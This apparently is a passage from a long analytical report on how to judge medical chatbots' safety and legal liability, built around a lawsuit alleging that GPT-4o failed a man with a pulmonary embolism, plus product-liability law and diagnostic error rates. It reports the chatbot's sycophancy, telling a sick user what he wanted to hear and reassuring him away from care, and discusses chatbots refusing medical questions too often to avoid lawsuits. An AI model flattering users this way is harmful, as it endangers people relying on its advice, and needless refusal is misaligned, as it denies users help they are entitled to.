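We could avoid rewarding companies for this by fixing the comparison at the care people had before chatbots became common. That's reasonable for Winters, who had recently been seeing doctors. It will be harder to apply to a child who is ten today and grows up asking AI about every illness, because they will have no earlier habit to compare with.

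### Settling for better than nothing

The baseline is lowest for people who would otherwise get no advice, so almost any advice passes. In the example, the chatbot reduces harm in the first group from 100 to 70 in 1,000. Suppose a more careful version would reduce it to 30 at little extra cost. The worse version would still pass under the realistic-alternative baseline, and the people harmed would be those the health system had already failed. A doctor at a free clinic ought to examine patients carefully even if they would otherwise see nobody, and it's hard to see why software should be different.

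These users may also have trouble noticing poor advice. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. In *Use of generative AI for health among urban youth in Pakistan*, which includes interviews with 20 young adults, participants consistently said that cost, long waits and scarce services pushed them toward chatbots. One valued ChatGPT because no therapist is available at 3 a.m. That is a real benefit, but someone in that position can't easily get a second opinion.

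The best reply is that the comparison with the alternative shows only whether people would be better off without the chatbot. If they would be worse off, a ban would hurt them. That doesn't mean the company has done enough, and Wachter himself rejects giving AI a "free pass".

### Who picks the comparison

Each side in a dispute can choose the alternative that suits it. Winters's lawyers compare ChatGPT with a physician, while OpenAI emphasizes people who can't reach one. Wachter has disclosed interests of his own.

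OpenAI's usage figures show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The company's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare and that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. About 60 percent of a person's waking week falls outside weekday clinic hours anyway, so the second figure is weaker evidence of unmet need than it sounds. Many of the after-hours questions could presumably have waited until morning.

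OpenAI also reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. Its state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, so either the weekly figure or the table is probably mislabeled. Even in Wyoming, which ranks first, only about 4 percent of health messages come from such places. These figures don't show that a typical user lives far from a hospital, though distance isn't the only barrier to care.

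An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the comparison before anyone sees the results. It could also require companies to report outcomes separately for users with and without access to care, so that gains in one group can't hide losses in the other.

### Licensing AI much as states license doctors

Wachter, Alon Bergman and Ezekiel Emanuel propose a more demanding check in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that regulators should license AI systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians.

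The AI would first take all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams, and have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases, much as a new doctor completes a residency. If it did well, it would receive a license for defined tasks in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand serious cases to a human, and the license would need renewing every year or two. Congress would have to create a federal office to run the system, funded by developer fees.

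This plan deals with the low baseline better than Wachter's slogan does. Bergman's rural patient now waits weeks or drives hours to see someone, which is a reason to allow the AI. But the pass mark comes from human doctors, so the patient's lack of options doesn't lower it. A public office would also set the test, so the company couldn't choose the comparison.

Such an assessment would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, which answers people at home without a supervising clinician or a defined set of tasks. Wachter wants a similar assessment for tools that patients use directly, covering their training, performance on simulated problems, privacy and bias, but he leaves open whether it should lead to formal certification or only a seal of approval. A chatbot could also score well on exams and still tell patients what they want to hear, as he thinks ChatGPT did with Winters. To detect this, examiners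 would have to test the chatbot in weeks-long conversations with simulated patients who don't want to see a doctor.

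## The case for judging by the safest system that could have been built

People who favor the best-available-system baseline treat a chatbot as a product, whereas a license with a pass mark taken from human test-takers treats it as a kind of doctor. If a car's brakes fail because the maker saved money on a part, the maker can't excuse the failure by pointing out that drivers' mistakes cause far more crashes than bad brakes do, because the owner could have had a car with working brakes. On this view, GPT-4o should be judged by whether OpenAI could reasonably have offered something safer, however well or badly doctors perform.

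The argument is that a company can redesign a chatbot in ways that nobody can redesign a doctor. Even careful doctors get tired and forget things, so the standard of care has to allow for some of that. A company decides how readily its chatbot agrees with users and how the chatbot responds when they describe an emergency. The company can test those choices before release and change them afterward.

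### Two tests for a defective design

California courts use two tests for a defective design, and Tech Justice Law alleges that GPT-4o fails both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

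The California Supreme Court set out both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader. Under the second, a jury can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost without creating equal dangers elsewhere. California doesn't strictly require this, but it is hard to call a design too risky without saying what the company should have done instead.

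In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Few people in 2025 had much experience of relying on a chatbot for medical care, and ChatGPT carried a warning that it could make mistakes. They might have expected an occasional wrong diagnosis, but probably not that it would guide a man who was too dizzy to walk across the floor without suggesting that he call anyone.

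Winters's lawyers add that OpenAI said ChatGPT could flag worrying conversations and pass them to trained people. But the OpenAI page they cite dates from August 2025, after his embolism, so it can't have shaped what he expected in June.

### Flattery, memory and the missing stop

The risk-utility test suits the case better, because the lawyers object to particular features of GPT-4o. The first is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Tech Justice Law quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this in April 2025 about an update it had released days earlier and was withdrawing. Winters's dizzy spells began in June, so the admission was not about the version he was using by then. It still helps his case, because it shows that OpenAI already knew its model could flatter users and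 was able to make it less flattering. A warm tone benefits someone who is ill and frightened, but a chatbot can be kind to a patient without agreeing that he should avoid the hospital.

Second, the lawyers criticize ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT saved details about Winters for use in later conversations, and from April 2025 it also drew on his past chats automatically. The feature was on by default. The saved details included that he was "faith-centered" and "seeks logical medical explanations". The lawyers argue that ChatGPT used this profile to keep him engaged.

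The claim that memory made the design worse is harder to support. Doctors want to know a patient's history, and Wachter had been reluctant to recommend chatbots for health questions partly because they lacked that history. The lawyers also list "compressed context windows" as a defect. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so they are in effect faulting ChatGPT for having both too much memory and too little. Their better argument is that OpenAI stored months of worsening symptoms and did nothing with them. A safer design would have kept the memory and used it to detect the decline of a man who reported a numb thigh in October and was crawling to the bathroom in June.

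The third complaint is that nothing interrupted these conversations. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI's moderation software scores each message for several kinds of risk and acts when a score passes a threshold. The lawyers say a reasonable company would have used "hard stops" for conversations involving medical care, and they compare this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide song lyrics. The comparison is weak because software can detect lyrics by matching them against a known text, but it has to infer a medical emergency from symptoms that are usually harmless.

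Some invented error rates show the difficulty. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day describes an emergency, and a detector catches 90 percent of the emergencies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Each day it would catch 36,000 emergencies and raise about two million false alarms, or roughly 55 per emergency caught. If every alarm ended the conversation, many people would lose help they needed.

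Ending the conversation might not have helped Winters. On 10 June he was lying on the bathroom floor, and he would have been left there with no advice. It would have been better for ChatGPT to tell him to call 911 and keep responding until help came. False alarms would then do much less harm, since a user with a harmless symptom could read the warning and continue the conversation.

OpenAI could also have offered Winters a different model. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a test that grades answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o scored 32 percent and OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 percent. Winters bought a paid subscription in June, and paying users could choose o3, though it was slower and more expensive to run. Most of the test conversations were short, so the scores don't show whether o3 would have flattered him over several months. But they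 make it hard for OpenAI to argue that GPT-4o was the best it could offer someone with a medical problem.

### Whether advice is a product

Two of Winters's claims are for strict liability, and they fail if ChatGPT is not a product. In the similarly named *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court applying California law ruled for the publisher. Judge Joseph Sneed distinguished the physical book, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. He worried that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every injury that followed, even when they had been careful.

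The mushroom hunters had a stronger argument from earlier cases that treated aeronautical charts as products. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use one. He added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. ChatGPT is software, but its output is mostly prose, like the encyclopedia.

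The European Union's highest court reached a similar result in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the advice was a service and the newspaper was only the medium for it, so the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. She could still sue under other rules, such as those for carelessness.

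Both courts could separate the advice from the object that carried it. Correcting the wrong word would not have made the newspaper a sounder object. ChatGPT is much harder to separate from its replies, because composing them is its main function. If training has made it too agreeable, that is a property of the software and will show up in conversations on any subject. A single false statement about dysautonomia looks more like the horseradish tip. A court could therefore accept the claims about flattery and reject a claim that rests only on the wrong diagnosis, which may be why Winters's lawyers emphasize design so heavily.

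A federal court in Florida made roughly this distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a chatbot on Character.AI. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the court refused to dismiss the design claim and rejected the company's argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* describes the product question as still open after that ruling. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but only at an early stage, and the case settled before anyone had to prove a defect. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

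OpenAI has told another Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The California proceeding that Winters has reportedly joined may settle the issue for his case. *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit already in that proceeding over a 23-year-old's suicide, relies on the same two tests, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If the plaintiffs fail to establish that ChatGPT is a product, Winters can still argue that OpenAI designed it carelessly. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, although SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes courts as still undecided about whether such features are products.

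### The new European rules

European lawmakers have settled part of the question by classing software as a product in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, so it would not have applied to Winters's conversations even if he had lived in Europe. Member states must also pass national laws to put it into effect, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that many were not making progress.

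The explanatory opening paragraphs of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) count AI systems that people use over the internet as products, but exclude "information", such as the content of e-books. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is part of how the product works or information that the product delivers. One passage favors injured users by making a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm.

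A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This is close to California's consumer-expectation test, but low expectations would be less of an excuse, because people who assumed that chatbots give terrible medical advice might still be entitled to something better. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, and a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor would therefore carry limited weight.

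The European Union doesn't quite adopt the best-available-system baseline, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or arrives later. Someone in Winters's position would have to show that GPT-4o was less safe than the public was entitled to expect, and o3's higher score would be only one piece of evidence. A company also escapes liability if scientific knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, both at release and for as long as the company controlled the product. OpenAI could hardly have used this defence for flattery by June 2025.

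Injured people often can't prove what went wrong inside an AI system, so the directive requires courts to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Once the injured person has established a defect, courts must presume that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

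For a patient like Winters, the presumption about causation would depend on how he described the injury. Late treatment is a typical result of false reassurance, but a blood clot from sitting in a recliner is less obviously so. The directive would also bar the company from reducing its payment on the ground that an emergency crew had missed the illness too. The company could pay less if the patient was at fault, for example by unreasonably ignoring people who told him to go to the hospital.

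### A baseline that rises

This baseline rises as technology improves, and some legal scholars think the standard for human professionals should rise with it. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposed two steps. First, when a computer is safer than the people it replaces, its maker should be liable only if the computer did worse than a reasonable person would have. This rule would encourage companies to automate dangerous work. Later, once such computers are common, courts should compare people with a "reasonable computer", so a person could be negligent for a mistake the computer would have avoided.

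Supporters of judging AI against the best available system would reject Abbott's first step. Suppose a chatbot misses an illness that most reasonable doctors would also have missed, but that it would have caught with a cheap, well-known fix. Abbott's rule would excuse the company, but a product designer would want to know why nobody applied the fix.

Scholars also disagree about the second step. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, quotes an earlier prediction by Michael Froomkin and colleagues that malpractice law will require doctors to use machines in some fields once those machines are demonstrably better. Berz, writing about English law, disagrees. Under that law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion is logically defensible. A doctor can't tell from a machine's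 better average whether it is right about a particular patient, and the average can hide worse results for a minority group. In her view, a doctor has a duty to use or follow an AI system only if an institution has endorsed it and the doctor can learn enough about how it works to make an informed judgment.

Berz's argument protects doctors who can't see inside a tool that someone else built, but it gives much less protection to the company that built the tool. OpenAI can test GPT-4o against its other models, look for groups of users who get worse advice, and withdraw a model that does badly. Berz also argues that a party that controlled the missing information shouldn't benefit in court from an AI system's opacity, which is similar to the European rule on disclosure.

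### One flaw in millions of conversations

A flaw in a chatbot can affect everyone who describes the same symptoms to it, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. About 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If a flaw seriously harmed one in a million of them each week, it would harm 230 people a week, and a single correction would protect them all. A repair that would be too expensive to justify for one doctor's practice may cost almost nothing per chatbot user, which is a strong reason to expect more of the company.

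Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Suppose doctors miss an illness in 10 of every 100 patients and a chatbot misses it in 5. If two doctors' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the illness in only one patient in 100. A chatbot asked twice may make the same mistake twice, so its figure could stay near 5. The real difference is smaller, because difficult cases mislead many doctors and chatbots vary their answers. Still, a system can be more accurate than any one doctor and protect patients less than two doctors would.

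According to the European Union's explanation of the directive, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective, as might happen with life-sustaining medical devices. Applying this to chatbots would take some care, since two people can use the same model and have very different conversations. Proof that GPT-4o flattered one user into staying at home would be much better evidence about another user who also resisted seeing doctors than about someone who asked a single question.

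### The average driver and the careful one

Regulators and companies have compared driverless cars with human drivers for years, and British law uses two of the baselines at once. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads that are safer than they would be without the cars. The first aim is like a professional standard, but with ordinary drivers in place of professionals, and the second uses the realistic alternative as its baseline. Neither requires a manufacturer to match the safest car on the market.

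The careful driver is a much tougher comparison than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In a 2025 Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles, the company's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. In 2022, Waymo had used reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Arizona to simulate how its system and a sober, always attentive driver would respond. The attentive driver avoided 62.5 percent of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75 percent. Waymo's lead over the careful driver was much smaller than its lead over the average one, though these were different kinds of test and Waymo ran both.

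Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Wachter's figure for Waymo was more than 200 million miles without causing one. A simple formula called the rule of three shows how much this proves. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If an event has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in *n* trials falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So if it hasn't happened in *n* trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

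The upper limit for 200 million miles is 3 divided by 200 million, or 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have recently averaged about 1.2. Waymo's record on deaths is therefore compatible with a rate somewhat worse than the human average. At the human rate, we would expect 2.4 deaths over that distance, with about a 9 percent chance of none. Waymo would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit down to 1.2.

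Even that would favor Waymo a little, because the figure for human drivers includes every death on the road, while Wachter counts only deaths that Waymo caused. He is probably right that Waymo is safer, but the injury figures support that conclusion much better than the absence of deaths does.

The same formula shows how little a clean test result proves about a chatbot. If examiners checked 1,000 randomly chosen health conversations and found no dangerous advice, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. If 230 million people each had one such conversation a week, up to 690,000 of them could get dangerous advice each week.

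### Why people forgive machines less

Many people already hold machines to a higher standard than humans. After an AI system misread a knee X-ray at a hospital in Copenhagen, Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) asked staff in the radiology department what error rate they would accept. On average they would accept 11.3 percent from humans and 6.8 percent from AI. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people surveyed in China would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

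Some of this is bias. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people demand very safe driverless cars partly because they believe they drive better than average themselves. Most of them can't be much better than average. If the hospital used the Copenhagen figures to decide who should read X-rays, it would reject an AI system that was wrong 9 percent of the time and keep humans who were wrong 11 percent of the time, even though patients would then get 20 more wrong readings in every 1,000.

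But people have good reasons to ask more of a machine. It may make the same mistake everywhere it is used, and a low average error rate in a test may not hold in another hospital. People also know that a company can improve its product, so their survey answers may reflect how good they think it ought to be, rather than how bad it would have to be before they preferred no product at all. The surveys don't separate these two judgments. A patient can sensibly choose the AI system with the 9 percent error rate today and still blame its maker for not fixing an obvious flaw.

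### Keeping a useful tool off the market

The main objection to this baseline is that it could deprive people of a tool that does more good than harm. In the earlier example, a chatbot reduced serious harm among people without access to care from 100 in every 1,000 to 70, and a more careful version would have reduced it to 30. If the careful version took a year to build and the law kept the first version off the market until then, 30 more people in every 1,000 would come to serious harm that year. Sneed accepted that strict liability can discourage innovation even for ordinary products. Companies that can't predict what they will owe may stop their chatbots from answering medical questions.

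Supporters can reply that calling a product defective doesn't have to keep it off the market. The company can release the first version, compensate the people injured by its avoidable flaws, and replace it when the better one is ready. Once the careful version exists, continuing to offer the old one would cause 40 injuries per 1,000 people each year, and it would be a poor excuse that the old one is still better than no help. The risk-utility test already counts a product's benefits, including its value to people who have no doctor. A design that nobody could have improved at a reasonable cost would usually pass, even if it sometimes hurt people.

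This reply works only if courts also count the harm from a chatbot's refusals. People who get a refusal and stay at home are much less likely to sue than people who have a transcript of bad advice to show a lawyer, so a company worried about lawsuits could make its chatbot refuse too often and call it safe. The safest system is the one whose users come to the least harm, and for someone with no doctor that will often be one that answers the question and says clearly when to get help.

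## How often human clinicians miss diagnoses

The emergency crew that examined Winters in June 2025 told him his condition appeared stable. If trained people often miss this illness, ChatGPT's failure to suspect it looks less unusual. That would help OpenAI most under the realistic-alternative baseline, because some people who would have seen a doctor instead would still have gone home undiagnosed. Under the other two baselines, a mistake isn't excused because it is common, but miss rates still show which illnesses are hard to recognize and where a safer system would do the most good.

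### Errors in emergency departments

The broadest recent figures come from *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review commissioned by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Using 279 studies from the United States and countries with similar emergency care, Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 5.7 percent of emergency visits involve a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis. The error harms the patient in 2.0 percent of visits and leads to death or serious permanent disability in about 0.3 percent. Americans make about 130 million emergency visits a year, so these rates would mean 7.4 million errors and roughly 370,000 people seriously harmed. Newman-Toker and colleagues still describe emergency diagnosis as highly accurate, given how hard the work is.

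The 5.7 percent comes from only two of the 279 studies. At a Spanish hospital in 2004, researchers compared 250 patients who came back within 72 hours with 250 who didn't. Outside reviewers found errors in 20 percent of the patients who returned and 4 percent of the others. Fewer than 1 percent of all patients returned, so the overall rate for people sent home was close to 4 percent. At a Swiss hospital, researchers followed 755 patients admitted from the emergency department. The diagnosis at discharge differed from the emergency diagnosis in 42 percent of cases, and the researchers judged the difference important in 12 percent.

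Newman-Toker and colleagues took a simple average of the two rates, which gives 5.7 percent. By their own figure, American hospitals admit 12.4 percent of emergency patients, and weighting the rates by that share gives about 5.1 percent. The difference is small, but the overall rate does depend on how many patients are admitted.

### Why the disease and the symptom matter

An average over all visits says little about any particular illness. The miss rate, which is the share of people with a condition whose clinicians don't recognize it at first, ranges from 1.5 percent for heart attacks to 56 percent for spinal abscess, an infection that can paralyze the patient by pressing on the spinal cord. But few people with back pain have an abscess, so a doctor who sends one of them home is almost always right. Newman-Toker and colleagues report both kinds of rate for three diseases:

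| Disease | Missed among people who had it | Found later among people sent home with a related symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5% | 0.2% (chest pain or breathlessness) |
| Stroke | 17% | 0.2% (headache) |
| Spinal abscess | 56% | 0.1% (back pain) |

The highest and lowest miss rates, for abscess and heart attack, both need qualification. The abscess figure comes from 119 patients in the US veterans' health system, 66 of whom clinicians had misdiagnosed. The reviewers formally excluded this study because it mixed emergency departments with ordinary clinics, but they quoted it as the best evidence available. The heart attack figure mostly counts people whom an emergency department sent home shortly before they were admitted to hospital on another visit. In a separate study of admitted heart attack patients, about a quarter had first received a different diagnosis. So emergency doctors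 rarely send heart attack patients home, but they initially misdiagnose much more than 1.5 percent of them.

Heart attacks are easier to detect than strokes partly because doctors have an electrocardiogram and a reliable blood test. Diagnosing a stroke depends more on what the doctor notices at the bedside. According to Newman-Toker and colleagues, doctors miss about 4 percent of strokes in patients who arrive with weakness, but about 40 percent in patients who arrive with dizziness or vertigo. Winters's main complaint for weeks was dizziness. If embolisms are also missed more often in patients with dizziness, the miss rate for all embolism patients would understate how hard his was to recognize.

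Miss rates also vary by hospital, from 0 to 29 percent for heart attacks in one study. If the baseline is the care a person would realistically have received otherwise, it depends on which hospital they would have gone to, since the national average may not describe the best or worst hospitals.

Doctors also differ in expertise. In a recent trial that Newman-Toker and colleagues describe, emergency teams correctly diagnosed only 9 of 68 patients whose dizziness came from a harmless inner-ear disorder. A specialist who had only a brief history and recordings of the patients' eye movements got 50 right. These errors rarely lead to lawsuits because the disorders are harmless, so studies based on malpractice claims include few of them.

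### Clinics, hospital wards and the national total

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom would otherwise have gone to a clinic or nowhere. In 2014, Hardeep Singh, who studies patient safety at Baylor College of Medicine, and two colleagues estimated that 5.08 percent of American adults, about 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year (*Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan*). They combined three large observational studies (*Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice*).

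For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of trained doctors reviewed 2,057 English family doctor consultations from 2013 and 2014. They agreed that the family doctor had possibly, probably or certainly missed a diagnostic opportunity in 4.3 percent of them. This figure can't be compared directly with Singh's 5.08 percent, which is a share of adults over a year rather than a share of consultations. At the English rate, someone with four unrelated consultations in a year would have about a 16 percent chance of at least one missed opportunity.

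The English reviewers judged that 37 percent of the missed opportunities caused moderate to severe avoidable harm, or about 1.6 percent of all consultations. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated harm in American primary care at around 0.1 percent of visits, based on 187 cases among 212,165 visits. Differences in method probably explain at least part of this 16-fold gap. The English reviewers read randomly chosen records, whereas much of the American research starts from events such as unplanned return visits, which many harmed patients never make.

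Diagnostic error rates are higher among hospital patients, who are sicker. Andrew Auerbach and colleagues (2024) examined the records of 2,428 patients who had died or been moved to intensive care at 29 American hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 23 percent. These patients were all gravely ill, so the figure doesn't apply to an ordinary ward. The 2026 study *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* is more representative. Its reviewers found errors in 52 of 347 general medical patients, or 15 percent.

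Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated the total serious harm across all these settings in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. They multiplied the number of Americans who develop each of 15 dangerous diseases in a year by the rate at which doctors miss the disease and the rate at which those misses seriously harm patients. They then assumed similar miss rates for other vascular diseases, infections and cancers, and scaled up the total to cover the remaining diseases. The result was 795,000 people killed or permanently disabled each year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. A stricter way of counting hospital cases reduced the estimate to 549,000.

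By this estimate, doctors initially miss a dangerous disease in about 11 percent of the people who have one. The chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis is less than 0.1 percent for someone who visits a doctor for any reason. According to the study, medical experts generally consider a miss rate of 0.5 to 1 percent acceptable for dangerous diseases. Doctors on average miss far more than that, so a chatbot that matched them would also fall well short of the experts' standard.

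### Pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism can cause breathlessness, chest pain or fainting, but so can many more common illnesses. Maughan, Jarman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Pulmonary embolism* that doctors in emergency departments and primary care initially misdiagnose 12 to 36 percent of patients with the condition. Many of these patients have no chest pain, and most have no symptoms of a clot in the leg.

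Kwok, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Misdiagnosis of pulmonary embolism and missed pulmonary embolism*, reviewed 18 studies with 2,053 patients and found that doctors had initially misdiagnosed 27.5 percent of embolism patients in emergency departments and 53.6 percent of those in hospital wards. Doctors most often mistook embolisms for pneumonia, bronchitis and other lung disease, followed by heart failure and coronary disease. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, so the reviewers added up the patients across studies.

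The emergency figure comes from three studies with 269 patients in total. Doctors misdiagnosed 26 of 100 patients in Turkey, 15 of 76 in China and 33 of 93 in France. The French patients were all 65 or older and short of breath, and the researchers recorded the doctor's diagnosis before any tests. The French error rate of 35 percent therefore measures first impressions, which some doctors presumably revised when the results came back. The Turkish study also counted mistakes made at outpatient clinics.

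The hospital figure combines an odder mix of studies, including autopsy studies, which can reveal clots nobody suspected while the patient was alive. One autopsy study, published in 1985, supplies about a third of the patients. Removing the autopsy studies lowers the rate only to about 51 percent, but some of the remaining studies count delays as misdiagnoses, regardless of who caused them. In a Turkish hospital, researchers classified an embolism as misdiagnosed if the diagnosis came more than seven days after the first symptoms, and 40 percent of cases met that definition. But the patients had waited an average of seven days before seeking help, and doctors' initial mistakes added only half a day.

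The rate depends heavily on how a late diagnosis is defined. Newman-Toker and colleagues pooled three studies of 2,757 patients and found late diagnoses in 20 percent, although two of the studies counted from the first symptom and one from the emergency visit. *Delayed Venous Thromboembolism Diagnosis and Mortality Risk*, a 2025 study of 3,525 patients with clots in the legs or lungs, found delays of more than 24 hours in about 80 percent and more than 72 hours in about 70 percent. The 80 percent figure is higher because it uses a one-day limit, which is much stricter than the seven-day limit behind the 20 percent figure.

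There is even less evidence on ambulance crews. *Prehospital Detection of Acute Pulmonary Embolism and Its Association with Clinical Outcomes*, a single-center study from October 2026, included only nine embolisms that crews identified and doctors later confirmed. That is too few to draw a firm conclusion about how often a crew like the one that saw Winters would recognize an embolism.

### When doctors rule a clot out

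Doctors who suspect an embolism usually score the patient's risk with a checklist and measure D-dimer, a substance released into the blood when a clot breaks down. If the results are reassuring, they can rule out an embolism without a scan. In primary care, fewer than 1 percent of the people cleared this way turn out to have a clot. Among patients referred to hospital by another doctor, the figure is up to about 3 percent for most of these methods.

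These low rates are compatible with a miss rate of 27.5 percent because each is calculated over a different group of patients. Suppose 10,000 patients come to a hospital and 200 of them have an embolism. Doctors suspect an embolism in 1,000 patients, including 150 of the 200, and test them. The tests miss 5 of the 150. The doctors never suspect an embolism in the other 50, so they miss 55 of the 200 in all, or 27.5 percent. If the tests raise no false alarms, the doctors clear 855 of the patients they tested, including the 5 whose embolism the tests missed.

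| Group counted | Clots missed | Size of group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 55 | 200 | 27.5% |
| All patients | 55 | 10,000 | 0.55% |
| Patients tested and cleared | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

In this example, almost all the misses happen because nobody thought of a clot. Better tests would help at most 5 patients, while a timely suggestion to consider an embolism might help the other 50. Nothing in Tech Justice Law's account suggests that anyone tested Winters for a clot in June 2025, so the failure rate of the tests is irrelevant to him. He should be compared with patients whose doctors had a chance to suspect an embolism, whether or not they did.

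The rate per visit also depends heavily on how common the disease is. In the example, 2 percent of patients have a clot, but the share among American emergency patients was about 0.08 percent from 2001 to 2010, according to *Pulmonary embolism in United States emergency departments, 2010–2018*. At that rate, 8 of the 10,000 would have a clot and doctors would miss about 2. The rate per visit would fall from 0.55 to 0.02 percent even though the doctors were no better at diagnosis.

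A company could make its chatbot look safer than emergency doctors by reporting that the chatbot misses an embolism in 0.55 percent of conversations, while the doctors miss 27.5 percent of embolisms. The chatbot's rate would be 50 times lower even if it missed exactly the same patients, because its rate includes conversations with people who have no embolism. Someone with a clot needs to know the miss rate among people with clots. A regulator estimating total injuries also needs to know how many users have clots.

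### One death and 250,000

Researchers agree that diagnostic errors are common but disagree sharply about the national totals. The review's estimate of harm in emergency departments comes mainly from a study of 503 patients at two Canadian hospitals, all treated in high-acuity areas for sicker patients. The researchers telephoned patients two weeks later and judged that 10 had suffered preventable harm from a diagnostic error. One of the 10 died, or 0.2 percent of all 503 patients. Applying that rate to every American emergency visit gives about 250,000 deaths a year.

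The patient who died had chest pain and an abnormal heart test, and the emergency department referred them to cardiology. The real cause was a tear in the aorta, according to ACEP Now, a publication of the American College of Emergency Physicians. A single death is compatible with a very wide range of true rates, and ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) gives the standard statistical range as 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year.

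Newman-Toker and colleagues called this range "implausibly wide" and replaced it with a narrower one based on other evidence. For example, among Americans over 65 whom emergency departments sent home with a non-lethal diagnosis, 0.12 percent died within a week. This makes a death rate of 1 percent from misdiagnosis hard to believe. But some of those people would have died whatever the doctors had decided, so the figure is much weaker support for a rate of 0.2 percent.

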